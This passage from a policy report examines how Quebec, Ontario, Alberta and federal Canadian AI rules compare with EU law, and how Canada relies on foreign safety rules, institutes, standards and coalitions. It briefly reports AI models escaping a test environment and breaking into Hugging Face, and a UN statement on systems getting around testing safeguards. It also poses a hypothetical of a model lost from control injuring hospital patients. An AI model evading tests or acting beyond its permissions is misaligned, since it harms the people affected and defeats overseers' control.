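| Human role | Right to human intervention and to contest the decision | Chance to submit observations to an employee who can review it |
| Highest percentages of turnover | 2% or 4%, depending on the duty | 2% for administrative penalties, 4% for court fines |

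Quebec's rule covers more decisions than the EU's because it doesn't require a decision to have a significant effect, but it gives people less power over those decisions. The matching percentages are hard to explain as coincidence. *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), by Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, acknowledges the EU model and credits Law 25 with bringing the province up to the EU's standard. This is a de jure effect inside Canada, and it happened while Ottawa was failing to pass its own privacy reform.

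The requirement to explain a decision may come partly from the Montréal Declaration. Section 12.1 requires "the principal factors and parameters" behind a decision, which is closer to the Declaration's "the most important factors and parameters" than to the GDPR's wording. But France had required its public bodies to disclose the parameters of algorithmic decisions since 2017, so Quebec's drafters had another model in French.

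The act also requires a business to conduct a privacy impact assessment when it buys, builds or overhauls a system that handles personal information, and another before it sends such information outside Quebec. A Montreal company that uses an AI service in Toronto may therefore have to assess Ontario's privacy protections, much as a European company would assess Canada's if there were no adequacy decision.

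### Enforcement and its limits

The Commission d'accès à l'information had an annual budget of $8.3 million and 73 authorised positions before Law 25. By 2026–27 it had $12.2 million and 92 positions. It has to oversee businesses, public bodies and health data, and decide disputes over access to government documents. The Commission considers the increase too small for its new responsibilities.

The Commission also doubts whether the law's approach suits AI. Notices and consent depend on people knowing who is using their data, but companies increasingly infer facts about people who never dealt with them. Procedural duties can make a risky practice look legitimate without restricting it. The Commission's 74 recommendations include an algorithmic impact analysis whenever a business or public body plans to automate decisions about people. It also suggests considering controls based on product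 safety law, as in the EU AI Act.

Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information has used its existing powers to put some pressure on AI users. In 2025, according to Chambers, it warned employers that they could face investigations and penalties over automated decisions and software that manages workers. In May 2026, it and its federal, British Columbian and Albertan counterparts published the results of their joint investigation of OpenAI. The Commission's president, Lise Girard, said in a statement that innovation alone could not justify infringing fundamental rights (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2026).

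### Public bodies, and the call for an AI law

Law 25 gave people similar rights when a Quebec public body makes a fully automated decision about them. In 2024, the province's digital ministry issued principles for the use of AI by public bodies. The Commission wants the government to specify in law what each body must publish about its AI systems and to keep a central register of them. A resident who suspects that software influenced a decision about her benefits may not now be able to look the system up.

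The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the province's innovation council, had already recommended a broader framework law in February 2024, after a consultation at the government's request. The law would govern the development and use of AI, but Quebec doesn't appear to have passed one. The province's AI rules therefore still depend mostly on whether a system uses personal information. Law 25 wouldn't protect factory workers, for example, if software misjudged when a machine was safe to approach.

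### Ontario and Alberta

Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, passed in November 2024, specifically addresses AI in the public sector. It allows the government to require public bodies to publish information about their AI systems, manage the risks and set up lines of accountability. The act covers hospitals, universities and municipalities as well as ministries, but leaves the details to regulations. Other parts of the act took effect in January 2025, but the AI provisions did not. A separate directive has required ministries and provincial agencies to manage AI risks since December 2024.

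The act's definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The EU also used the OECD definition for its AI Act, so Ontario shares some terms with the EU without having adopted its rules.

Ontario imposes only one AI duty on private employers. Since 1 January 2026, those with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job postings whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They don't have to explain how the software works, test it for bias or offer a human review. If most large employers use similar software, an applicant who learns that AI is involved can do little with the information.

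Alberta's Protection of Privacy Act, in force since June 2025, requires public bodies to notify people when they collect personal information that they intend to put into an automated system that generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions. This rule covers more than Quebec's because it includes recommendations even when an official makes the final decision. But it gives people no right to an explanation, and Alberta's private-sector privacy law has no equivalent rule.

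The Calgary hiring-software firm from earlier examples would therefore face more pressure from other provinces than from its own. An Ontario customer would have to mention the software in its job postings. A Quebec customer that let the software reject applicants automatically would have to explain each rejection on request, and would probably ask the firm for the reasons. If the firm builds an explanation feature for Quebec, it may offer it to all customers, for the same cost reasons that apply to European rules. No one seems to have measured whether firms do this.

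### Substitute for law, or preparation for it

One argument for using declarations instead of laws is speed. The Montréal team took 13 months. Its text also has signatories in France, Mexico and Morocco, whom Quebec couldn't regulate in their own countries. Principles can also cover matters that are hard to define in a statute, such as whether a chatbot makes people lonelier. Even an unenforced list of questions is useful to a company that wants to behave well but doesn't know where to start.

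Critics think declarations substitute for law in a worse sense, by letting companies look responsible while legislators wait. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about the EU guidelines, which he had helped write. He complained that the expert group had softened its "red lines", the uses of AI it had planned to rule out, and called the result "ethics washing". The Montréal Declaration is open to some of the same suspicion because Pineau held a position at Facebook and the declaration is easy to sign.

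Participants in the Montréal Declaration, however, wanted legislation. Every discussion table agreed on three priorities for responsible AI, and the declaration's report lists legal provisions first, ahead of training and independent oversight bodies. Bengio later urged Parliament to pass AIDA. On this view, a declaration gives legislators terms to use and shows them that the public will support rules.

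Quebec's record gives this second view modest support. The province passed Law 25 less than three years after the Declaration, so the Declaration evidently didn't persuade legislators that voluntary principles were enough. But they legislated where they already had a privacy act, a regulator and a European model. Quebec had no such base for the Declaration's more ambitious proposals, such as testing products before sale and giving authorities access to code, and it still has no general law on them. A declaration may therefore help a reform that is already possible, but it seems unable to start one alone.

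The federal government comes closer to using the Declaration as a substitute for legislation, since its strategy cites the Declaration as evidence of leadership but proposes no general AI law.

### What a province can't do

The Constitution Act, 1867 gives provinces power over "property and civil rights in the province". This power covers most contracts, jobs, consumer protection and privacy in local business, so it supports Law 25 and Ontario's hiring rule, but it does not extend to several kinds of AI regulation.

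A province can't regulate the employment practices of banks, airlines or telecommunications companies, because these fall under Parliament's jurisdiction. Ontario's rule on job postings therefore doesn't bind a bank in Toronto, even if the bank uses the same software as an insurance company that the rule does bind. But federally regulated companies aren't exempt from all provincial law. In 2014, the Supreme Court of Canada applied Quebec's consumer protection rules to bank-issued credit cards.

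Provinces can punish breaches of their own valid laws, but only Parliament can make criminal law. For example, a province could fine a company for using an unapproved AI system in the province's hospitals, but it couldn't create a general crime of building a dangerous model. If a valid federal law conflicts with a provincial one, the federal law prevails.

The territorial limit matters most for advanced AI. Quebec could probably require developers to test a model before offering it to people in the province, but it couldn't regulate the same model's release in Ontario or California. A developer that disliked the rule could withdraw from Quebec, which has about nine million people, and keep the rest of the Canadian market. A province also can't control exports or sign a treaty on Canada's behalf, although Ottawa needs the provinces to carry out any treaty terms that fall within their powers.

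Parliament could set one rule for the whole country, but its authority over AI is not certain. AIDA relied partly on the federal power over international and interprovincial trade. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected a national securities law based on the trade power because much of it dealt with the day-to-day regulation of a provincial matter. In 2020, the court upheld a federal ban on forced genetic testing as criminal law by only five votes to four, after the Quebec government challenged it.

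## What spillover does for AI safety standards

No Canadian government requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so Canadians depend on tests that foreign governments require or that companies choose to run. In theory, this may not matter much. If developers train one model for the whole world, strict rules in one large market should make AI safer everywhere.

### The one-model argument

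Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A large market requires developers to test their models for serious dangers and reduce any they find.
2. Developers comply because they don't want to lose that market.
3. Each developer trains one model and offers it worldwide.
4. The safety measures are part of the model, so every user gets them.
5. The measures make the model less dangerous.

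If all five are true, Canadians get a safer model without passing a law.

The EU does require testing, but the AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, so European officials have little reason to ask about problems that arise only in Canada. This hardly matters for the gravest dangers, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in Canada as in Europe. But a model could pass every test the EU requires and still give bad safety advice in Inuktitut. The Canadian AI Safety Institute does a little testing of this kind itself. It has contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests of models in several languages, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing from the federal industry department.

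Companies with large European sales will usually comply with the EU's rules, but developers that have few sales there or give away their models may not. How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Suppose that 90 per cent of Canadians' AI use involves models whose developers follow the rules, and that the rules prevent a fifth of accidents with those models. If accidents are spread evenly across all use, Canada has 18 per cent fewer of them. Someone planning a cyberattack, however, can choose which model to use, and will choose one from the other 10 per cent if any of them is capable enough. The rules will then have prevented very little, though they may still delay attacks if the least careful developers are also behind technically.

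Developers also don't always offer a single version of a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, were the same model with different safeguards. And a model can behave differently once a customer connects it to other software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has published advice on testing whole systems for this reason, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a Calgary company gives a model control over pipeline valves, the developer's tests for European regulators may reveal little about what could go wrong.

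The premise that safety measures are part of the model is the weakest of the five. When testing finds a problem, the developer decides what to do about it. If it retrains the model, everyone benefits. If it adds a filter, it can turn the filter on only in Europe. EU law also would not prevent it from keeping the model out of Europe and selling it in Canada. A developer that did this with a model it considered dangerous would risk its reputation, and the US government might step in. But the EU's rules would not protect Canadians in that case, even though the tests had found the most serious kind of problem.

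Outsiders have difficulty checking whether the measures work. In November 2026, several European think tanks sent EU leaders an open letter on AI safety. According to Uuk's summary, they complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports, including claims about how much computing power a developer used and how its models did in tests. Even honest developers can get different results from the same test if they use different settings or put different amounts of effort into drawing out what a model can do.

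The argument is stronger for accidents that happen before release. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it made no difference where OpenAI sold its products. A rule that made developers test more securely would protect Canadians even from models that no Canadian used, provided the rule covered internal testing. Whether the AI Act covers such testing is disputed.

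Foreign rules probably make Canadians somewhat safer from accidents involving the leading companies' models. They offer less protection against deliberate misuse, and they don't guarantee that a developer will treat Canada as carefully as it treats Europe.

### Duties on the model and duties on the service

How much Canadians gain from a foreign legal duty depends mostly on whether the developer applies it to the model itself or only to its service in one market.

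| Duty | Where the work happens | Likely benefit in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | The developer's own systems | Full, because a thief could use a copy anywhere |
| Testing before release | The model | Depends on how the developer fixes what it finds |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | The model | Nearly full, unless some customers get another version |
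| Screening requests and answers | Filters around the model | Only if the developer leaves the filters on in Canada |
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | The product | Common, but easy to withdraw |
| Explanations, complaints and human review | Each dealing with a customer | Small without a Canadian law |

A bank in Toronto could use an American model to help decide who gets a mortgage. Even if the developer tested the model thoroughly and secured its weights, the bank and Canadian law would still determine whether a rejected applicant can have a person review her file.

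Developers can often choose whether to put a safeguard in the model or in the service around it. To stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, for example, a developer can train it to refuse or run a separate classifier that blocks the requests. A law that only requires developers to reduce the risk leaves this choice to them. Safeguards in the weights are more likely to reach Canada, but a company can update a classifier much faster than it can retrain a model, which is useful when someone has just found a new jailbreak. Legislators who wanted their rules to protect as many foreigners as possible might therefore end up with worse safeguards at home.

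### What Canadians don't get

Canadians can't enforce most of the rights in foreign AI laws. The EU AI Act entitles some people to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision about them, but it covers affected people only if they are in the EU. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain to a national authority about a breach, so a Canadian could perhaps use it. The authority would have to take the complaint into account in its work but wouldn't owe her a remedy.

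Canadian law offers her more help. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports the result of a joint privacy investigation of the company. She could also sue for negligence, where foreign rules might help her. Canadian courts treat the breach of a Canadian statute as evidence of negligence but not as proof. A foreign rule would presumably count for less, but her lawyer could still use it to show what careful developers do elsewhere.

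Canada also has no vote on these rules. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026, Canadians who might have benefited from them had no representative in the decision. Individual Canadians have had some influence, such as Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But he took part as an expert and was not accountable to Canadian voters.

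The third gap is in incident reporting. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report to the authority of the member state where the incident happened, which leaves no obvious recipient for an incident in Canada. California's frontier-model law sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. The Office of Emergency Services is also due to publish an annual summary with identifying details removed, which Canadians will be able to read.

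Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model, and the model disrupts equipment in a Hamilton hospital and injures patients. The developer would probably have to report the incident to California within 15 days, but it would have no equivalent duty to report it to Ottawa. Canadian rules might require the hospital to report a failed medical device or the developer to report a leak of personal data, but they would not require anyone to explain how the developer lost control of the model.

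Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement. No such arrangement with Canada appears to exist for AI. It's also unclear which Canadian body would qualify, since the AI Safety Institute does research and has no regulatory role.

### What the safety institutes share

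The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. According to ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute funds outside researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and runs government projects, including joint tests with other countries. By late 2025 it had started 13 government projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

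Canada's institute belongs to an international network with nine other members: Australia, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and promised to share information and research, according to The Logic. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Canadian institute has kept its own name, but the network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change that the UK government says reflects its evolving priorities.

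The new name fits what the network does. In 2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping records. The guidance is useful because governments can't rely on one another's tests until they agree on how to run them. But the Canadian government wouldn't learn from it that a particular model had broken into a computer network, and no public agreement appears to oblige members to pass on incident reports.

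Canada has also made agreements with individual countries. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says its agreement with Canada covers the exchange of information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations. Canada and South Korea made a similar agreement in July 2026 (Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). Canada and Britain have a $1 million partnership to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such agreements make it easier for officials to call each other when something goes wrong, but they don't give Canada a right to any document.

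Some secrecy is reasonable. In a July 2026 article on what evaluators should publish, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about purposes and methods, but accepted that evaluators should withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons or working jailbreaks. A government may need those details to defend its own systems, and it can get them only from someone who trusts it to keep them secret.

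The United States has had better access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give a US agency early access to their models.

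Canada's access has depended more on circumstances. The institute has an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, the leading Canadian developer. Global News (2026) reported in June that the government got access to Mythos by joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security weaknesses. The White House had opposed an earlier plan to widen access to Mythos, and the US export order in June showed that Washington could easily cut that access off.

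After the killings in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI said that under its new guidelines it would have told the police about the attacker's messages (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). In April, AI minister Evan Solomon said Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report on them (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). That is more than most governments Canada's size have obtained from a foreign developer. But OpenAI agreed under public pressure, and Canada would have trouble getting the same access from a company that wasn't in the news.

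Canada could also use the G7's reporting framework, launched in 2025, under which companies answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices and incidents. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) thought no other transparency scheme had as much support from companies and governments, including American ones. But the framework is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers. A company that completes the questionnaire can use the scheme's brand even if its answers are wrong or its safety practices are poor. The paper suggests that governments make the reports compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding.

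### How technical standards carry rules abroad

AI laws tend to state their requirements in general terms. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but an engineer in Calgary can't tell from that wording what to measure. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details.

In the EU, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a legal requirement. Committees of experts, many of them company employees, draft the standard, and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirement. A company can comply another way, but it must then prove that its method is good enough. Most exporters will probably prefer the standard, and once their engineers have learned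 it, they may use it for Canadian products too. Any omissions in the standard would spread the same way, as Almada and Radu warned.

While they wait for the delayed European standards, companies can follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI that Canada has adopted. It was published in December 2023 and covers who is responsible, how staff assess risks and effects on people, and how managers check that these processes work. Auditors certify a company by examining how it manages AI, so a certificate doesn't show that any particular product is safe.

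An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not show compliance with the AI Act. International management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people. A hiring-software company could manage the risk to its own business by buying insurance against discrimination claims, but this would not help rejected applicants. The European committee has therefore been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act. A Canadian firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some, but not all, of the work needed to comply.

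The Standards Council of Canada, a federal Crown corporation, represents the country in the international standards bodies. It also accredits, or confirms the competence of, the organisations that test and certify products. Canada votes on ISO standards through the Council but has no vote in CEN or CENELEC. Its best chance of shaping European standards is therefore to help write international ones that the Europeans later adopt, as they already have for some basic AI terminology. According to the Government of Canada, Canada published the world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI in 2025. A small country can have some influence on subjects like this one by drafting a standard first.

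The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification could help exporters if the government bases it on the European standards, because a firm could then use much of the same evidence to prepare for both. If the government writes its own criteria, exporters will have to satisfy two sets.

### Whether Canadian bodies can certify for the EU

Some exporters won't need an outside certifier, because the provider carries out its own conformity assessment for most of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, including hiring. The Calgary firm would have to assemble the documents, check its software against the requirements and sign a declaration. It might hire a Canadian consultant to help, but it would remain responsible for the result.

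The Winnipeg company with the stroke-detection software would need an outside body to assess the software if it sold in Europe, because EU law requires this for most medical software of that kind. Canada's trade agreement with the EU, applied provisionally since 2017, has a protocol under which each side accepts certain test results and certificates from the other's approved bodies. The protocol covers goods such as machinery, toys, electrical equipment and radio equipment, but medical devices are only on a list of categories that the two sides may add later. The company would therefore have to use a body that the EU recognises under its own medical device rules.

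Machinery with built-in AI is harder to classify. A Canadian body can already assess some machines for the European market, but the protocol that allows this predates the AI Act and doesn't mention AI. Extending it to AI would give Canada the kind of agreement that Article 39 of the Act requires before the EU can authorise foreign assessors. Until then, Canadian bodies appear unable to certify AI systems under the Act.

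Such an extension would make it cheaper for Canadian firms to follow European rules. It wouldn't give Canada any influence over the rules themselves.

### The Sovereign Technology Alliance

Canada has tried to gain that influence mainly by working with other governments. In February 2026 it launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. The two countries plan to share AI models and computing infrastructure, take similar approaches to safety, and develop common standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI. Canada wants more countries to join.

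Germany is a useful partner because it votes on EU legislation and its experts help write European standards. If Canadian and German researchers develop a good test for dangerous capabilities, Germany can propose it in Brussels, where Canada has no seat. But the Alliance is mostly an industrial project, and its safety work may get less attention than its data centres.

The two governments are also funding a technical approach to safety. In September, Solomon announced that they would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montréal, with $150 million coming from Canada (The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026)). LawZero is developing Scientist AI, which is meant to be trustworthy by design and to oversee AI agents built by other companies. If it works, Canada could improve safety abroad by supplying a product that developers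 want, without regulating them. But LawZero has not yet shown that it works, and a developer in a hurry may not use it unless a regulator or a customer insists.

### The Technology Stability Board

Canada's most ambitious proposal began at the G7 summit in June 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum for countries to agree on AI standards and Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead any such effort, and that Carney said the United States could.

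By September, Canada was promoting a "Technology Stability Board". Solomon said it would evaluate AI models before their release, and that he had discussed it with his G7 and G20 counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The think tanks that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support the Canadian proposal. The board doesn't yet appear to have a charter, a budget or a list of members.

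The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators but can't give orders to any of them. Each year it lists the banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. Royal Bank of Canada joined the list in 2017. The Board also reviews how well its members carry out what they have agreed to do.

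An AI board could work like the Financial Stability Board. It might recommend a level of security for models with a certain capability, and each member's regulator would enforce that on the developers it supervises. However, Canada has a banking regulator but no equivalent for frontier models. A Canadian government that agreed to a recommendation would have no statute under which to apply it to Cohere, let alone OpenAI. The United States belongs to the Financial Stability Board, and an AI board without the United States would have no regulator with direct authority over most of the leading developers.

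Solomon's version would do more than the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't examine individual products before banks sell them. To test models before release, the new board would need technical staff, secure computing facilities and access to unreleased models. Developers already give the US government such access, but they might hesitate to give it to an organisation with 20 member governments, any of which could leak.

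The financial board's current chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, cautioned governments about the risks of frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). His warning lends some support to Carney's idea from someone who knows how the original board works.

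### The UN statement and the American refusal

On 22 September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries, including Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The countries said that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help countries verify compliance and call governments together when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

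Verification is the most demanding item on that list, because it would mean checking what developers do instead of accepting their reports. But countries are only asked to explore the idea, and about a tenth of the UN's members signed the statement.

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. When Carney said in June that he was willing to let Washington lead, he had assumed that it wanted to. But Trump was objecting to international control, and the US government had shown that summer that it was willing to restrict American models itself. When asked the next day whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to his domestic bills and the money for Bengio.

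Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the Commission, saw the new Congress as an opening for talks on global rules, though not a quick one. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but it can't make the US president negotiate a treaty.

### The Council of Europe convention

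The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Canada isn't a member, but it helped negotiate the treaty and signed it in February 2025. Canada doesn't appear to have ratified the treaty, and signing alone doesn't commit it to carrying out the terms.

Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful uses, and consider whether to ban some of them. These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence or most research before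 release. Countries will report to one another on what they have done, but no court will hear complaints under the convention.

If Canada ratified the convention, it would most likely face pressure to improve its rules for government AI, which the federal directive on automated decisions already partly covers. Ratification would have little effect on how foreign developers test for dangerous capabilities.

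### The case for and against relying on coalitions

Coalitions appeal to Canada because it can do little alone. At a discussion of Bengio's International AI Safety Report in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The adviser therefore wanted a coalition of middle powers. Another participant, who had recently visited California, said many people working on frontier models were very worried about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to act because they didn't trust the American government to do so in good faith. Both spoke anonymously, and people who attend such events are likely to favour regulation, so their comments are weak evidence of what developers as a whole would accept.

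The economics of a firm's choice support the idea better. Suppose a Canadian testing law would cost a developer $6 million a year, and the developer makes $4 million a year in profit in Canada. It would leave. If five countries of that size adopt the same rule and accept the same tests, the cost is still about $6 million, but the developer would lose $20 million in profit by leaving, so it stays. If each country requires its own tests, the cost rises to $30 million and the developer leaves all five. A coalition therefore gives its members leverage only if they agree on one set of requirements, so common evaluation standards may be the most valuable part of the Sovereign Technology Alliance.

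There are three main reasons for doubt. First, the United States can stop a model's release or change the terms of access whatever a coalition decides. Second, coalitions are slow. Governments created the financial board that Carney admires only after a crisis had shown them how harmful delay could be. Third, governments can use international talks as a reason to do nothing at home. As da Mota and colleagues paraphrase him, Solomon said in 2025 that Canada would not "go it alone" on comprehensive AI regulation. If every middle power waits for the others, Canada will have joined many statements without changing any developer's conduct, which is roughly the criticism people make of the Montréal Declaration.

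Canada needs allies for verification, because it can't inspect an American developer's laboratories by itself, but it can learn about incidents without their help. Parliament could require any developer that serves Canadians to send Ottawa a copy of each incident report it files in California, New York or Brussels. The developer would already have written the report, so the extra cost would be tiny and would give it little reason to leave Canada. Canada would also need a body with the legal power to receive the reports and keep them confidential. That body could then ask the EU for an information-sharing arrangement under Article 78 and represent Canada on a Technology Stability Board.
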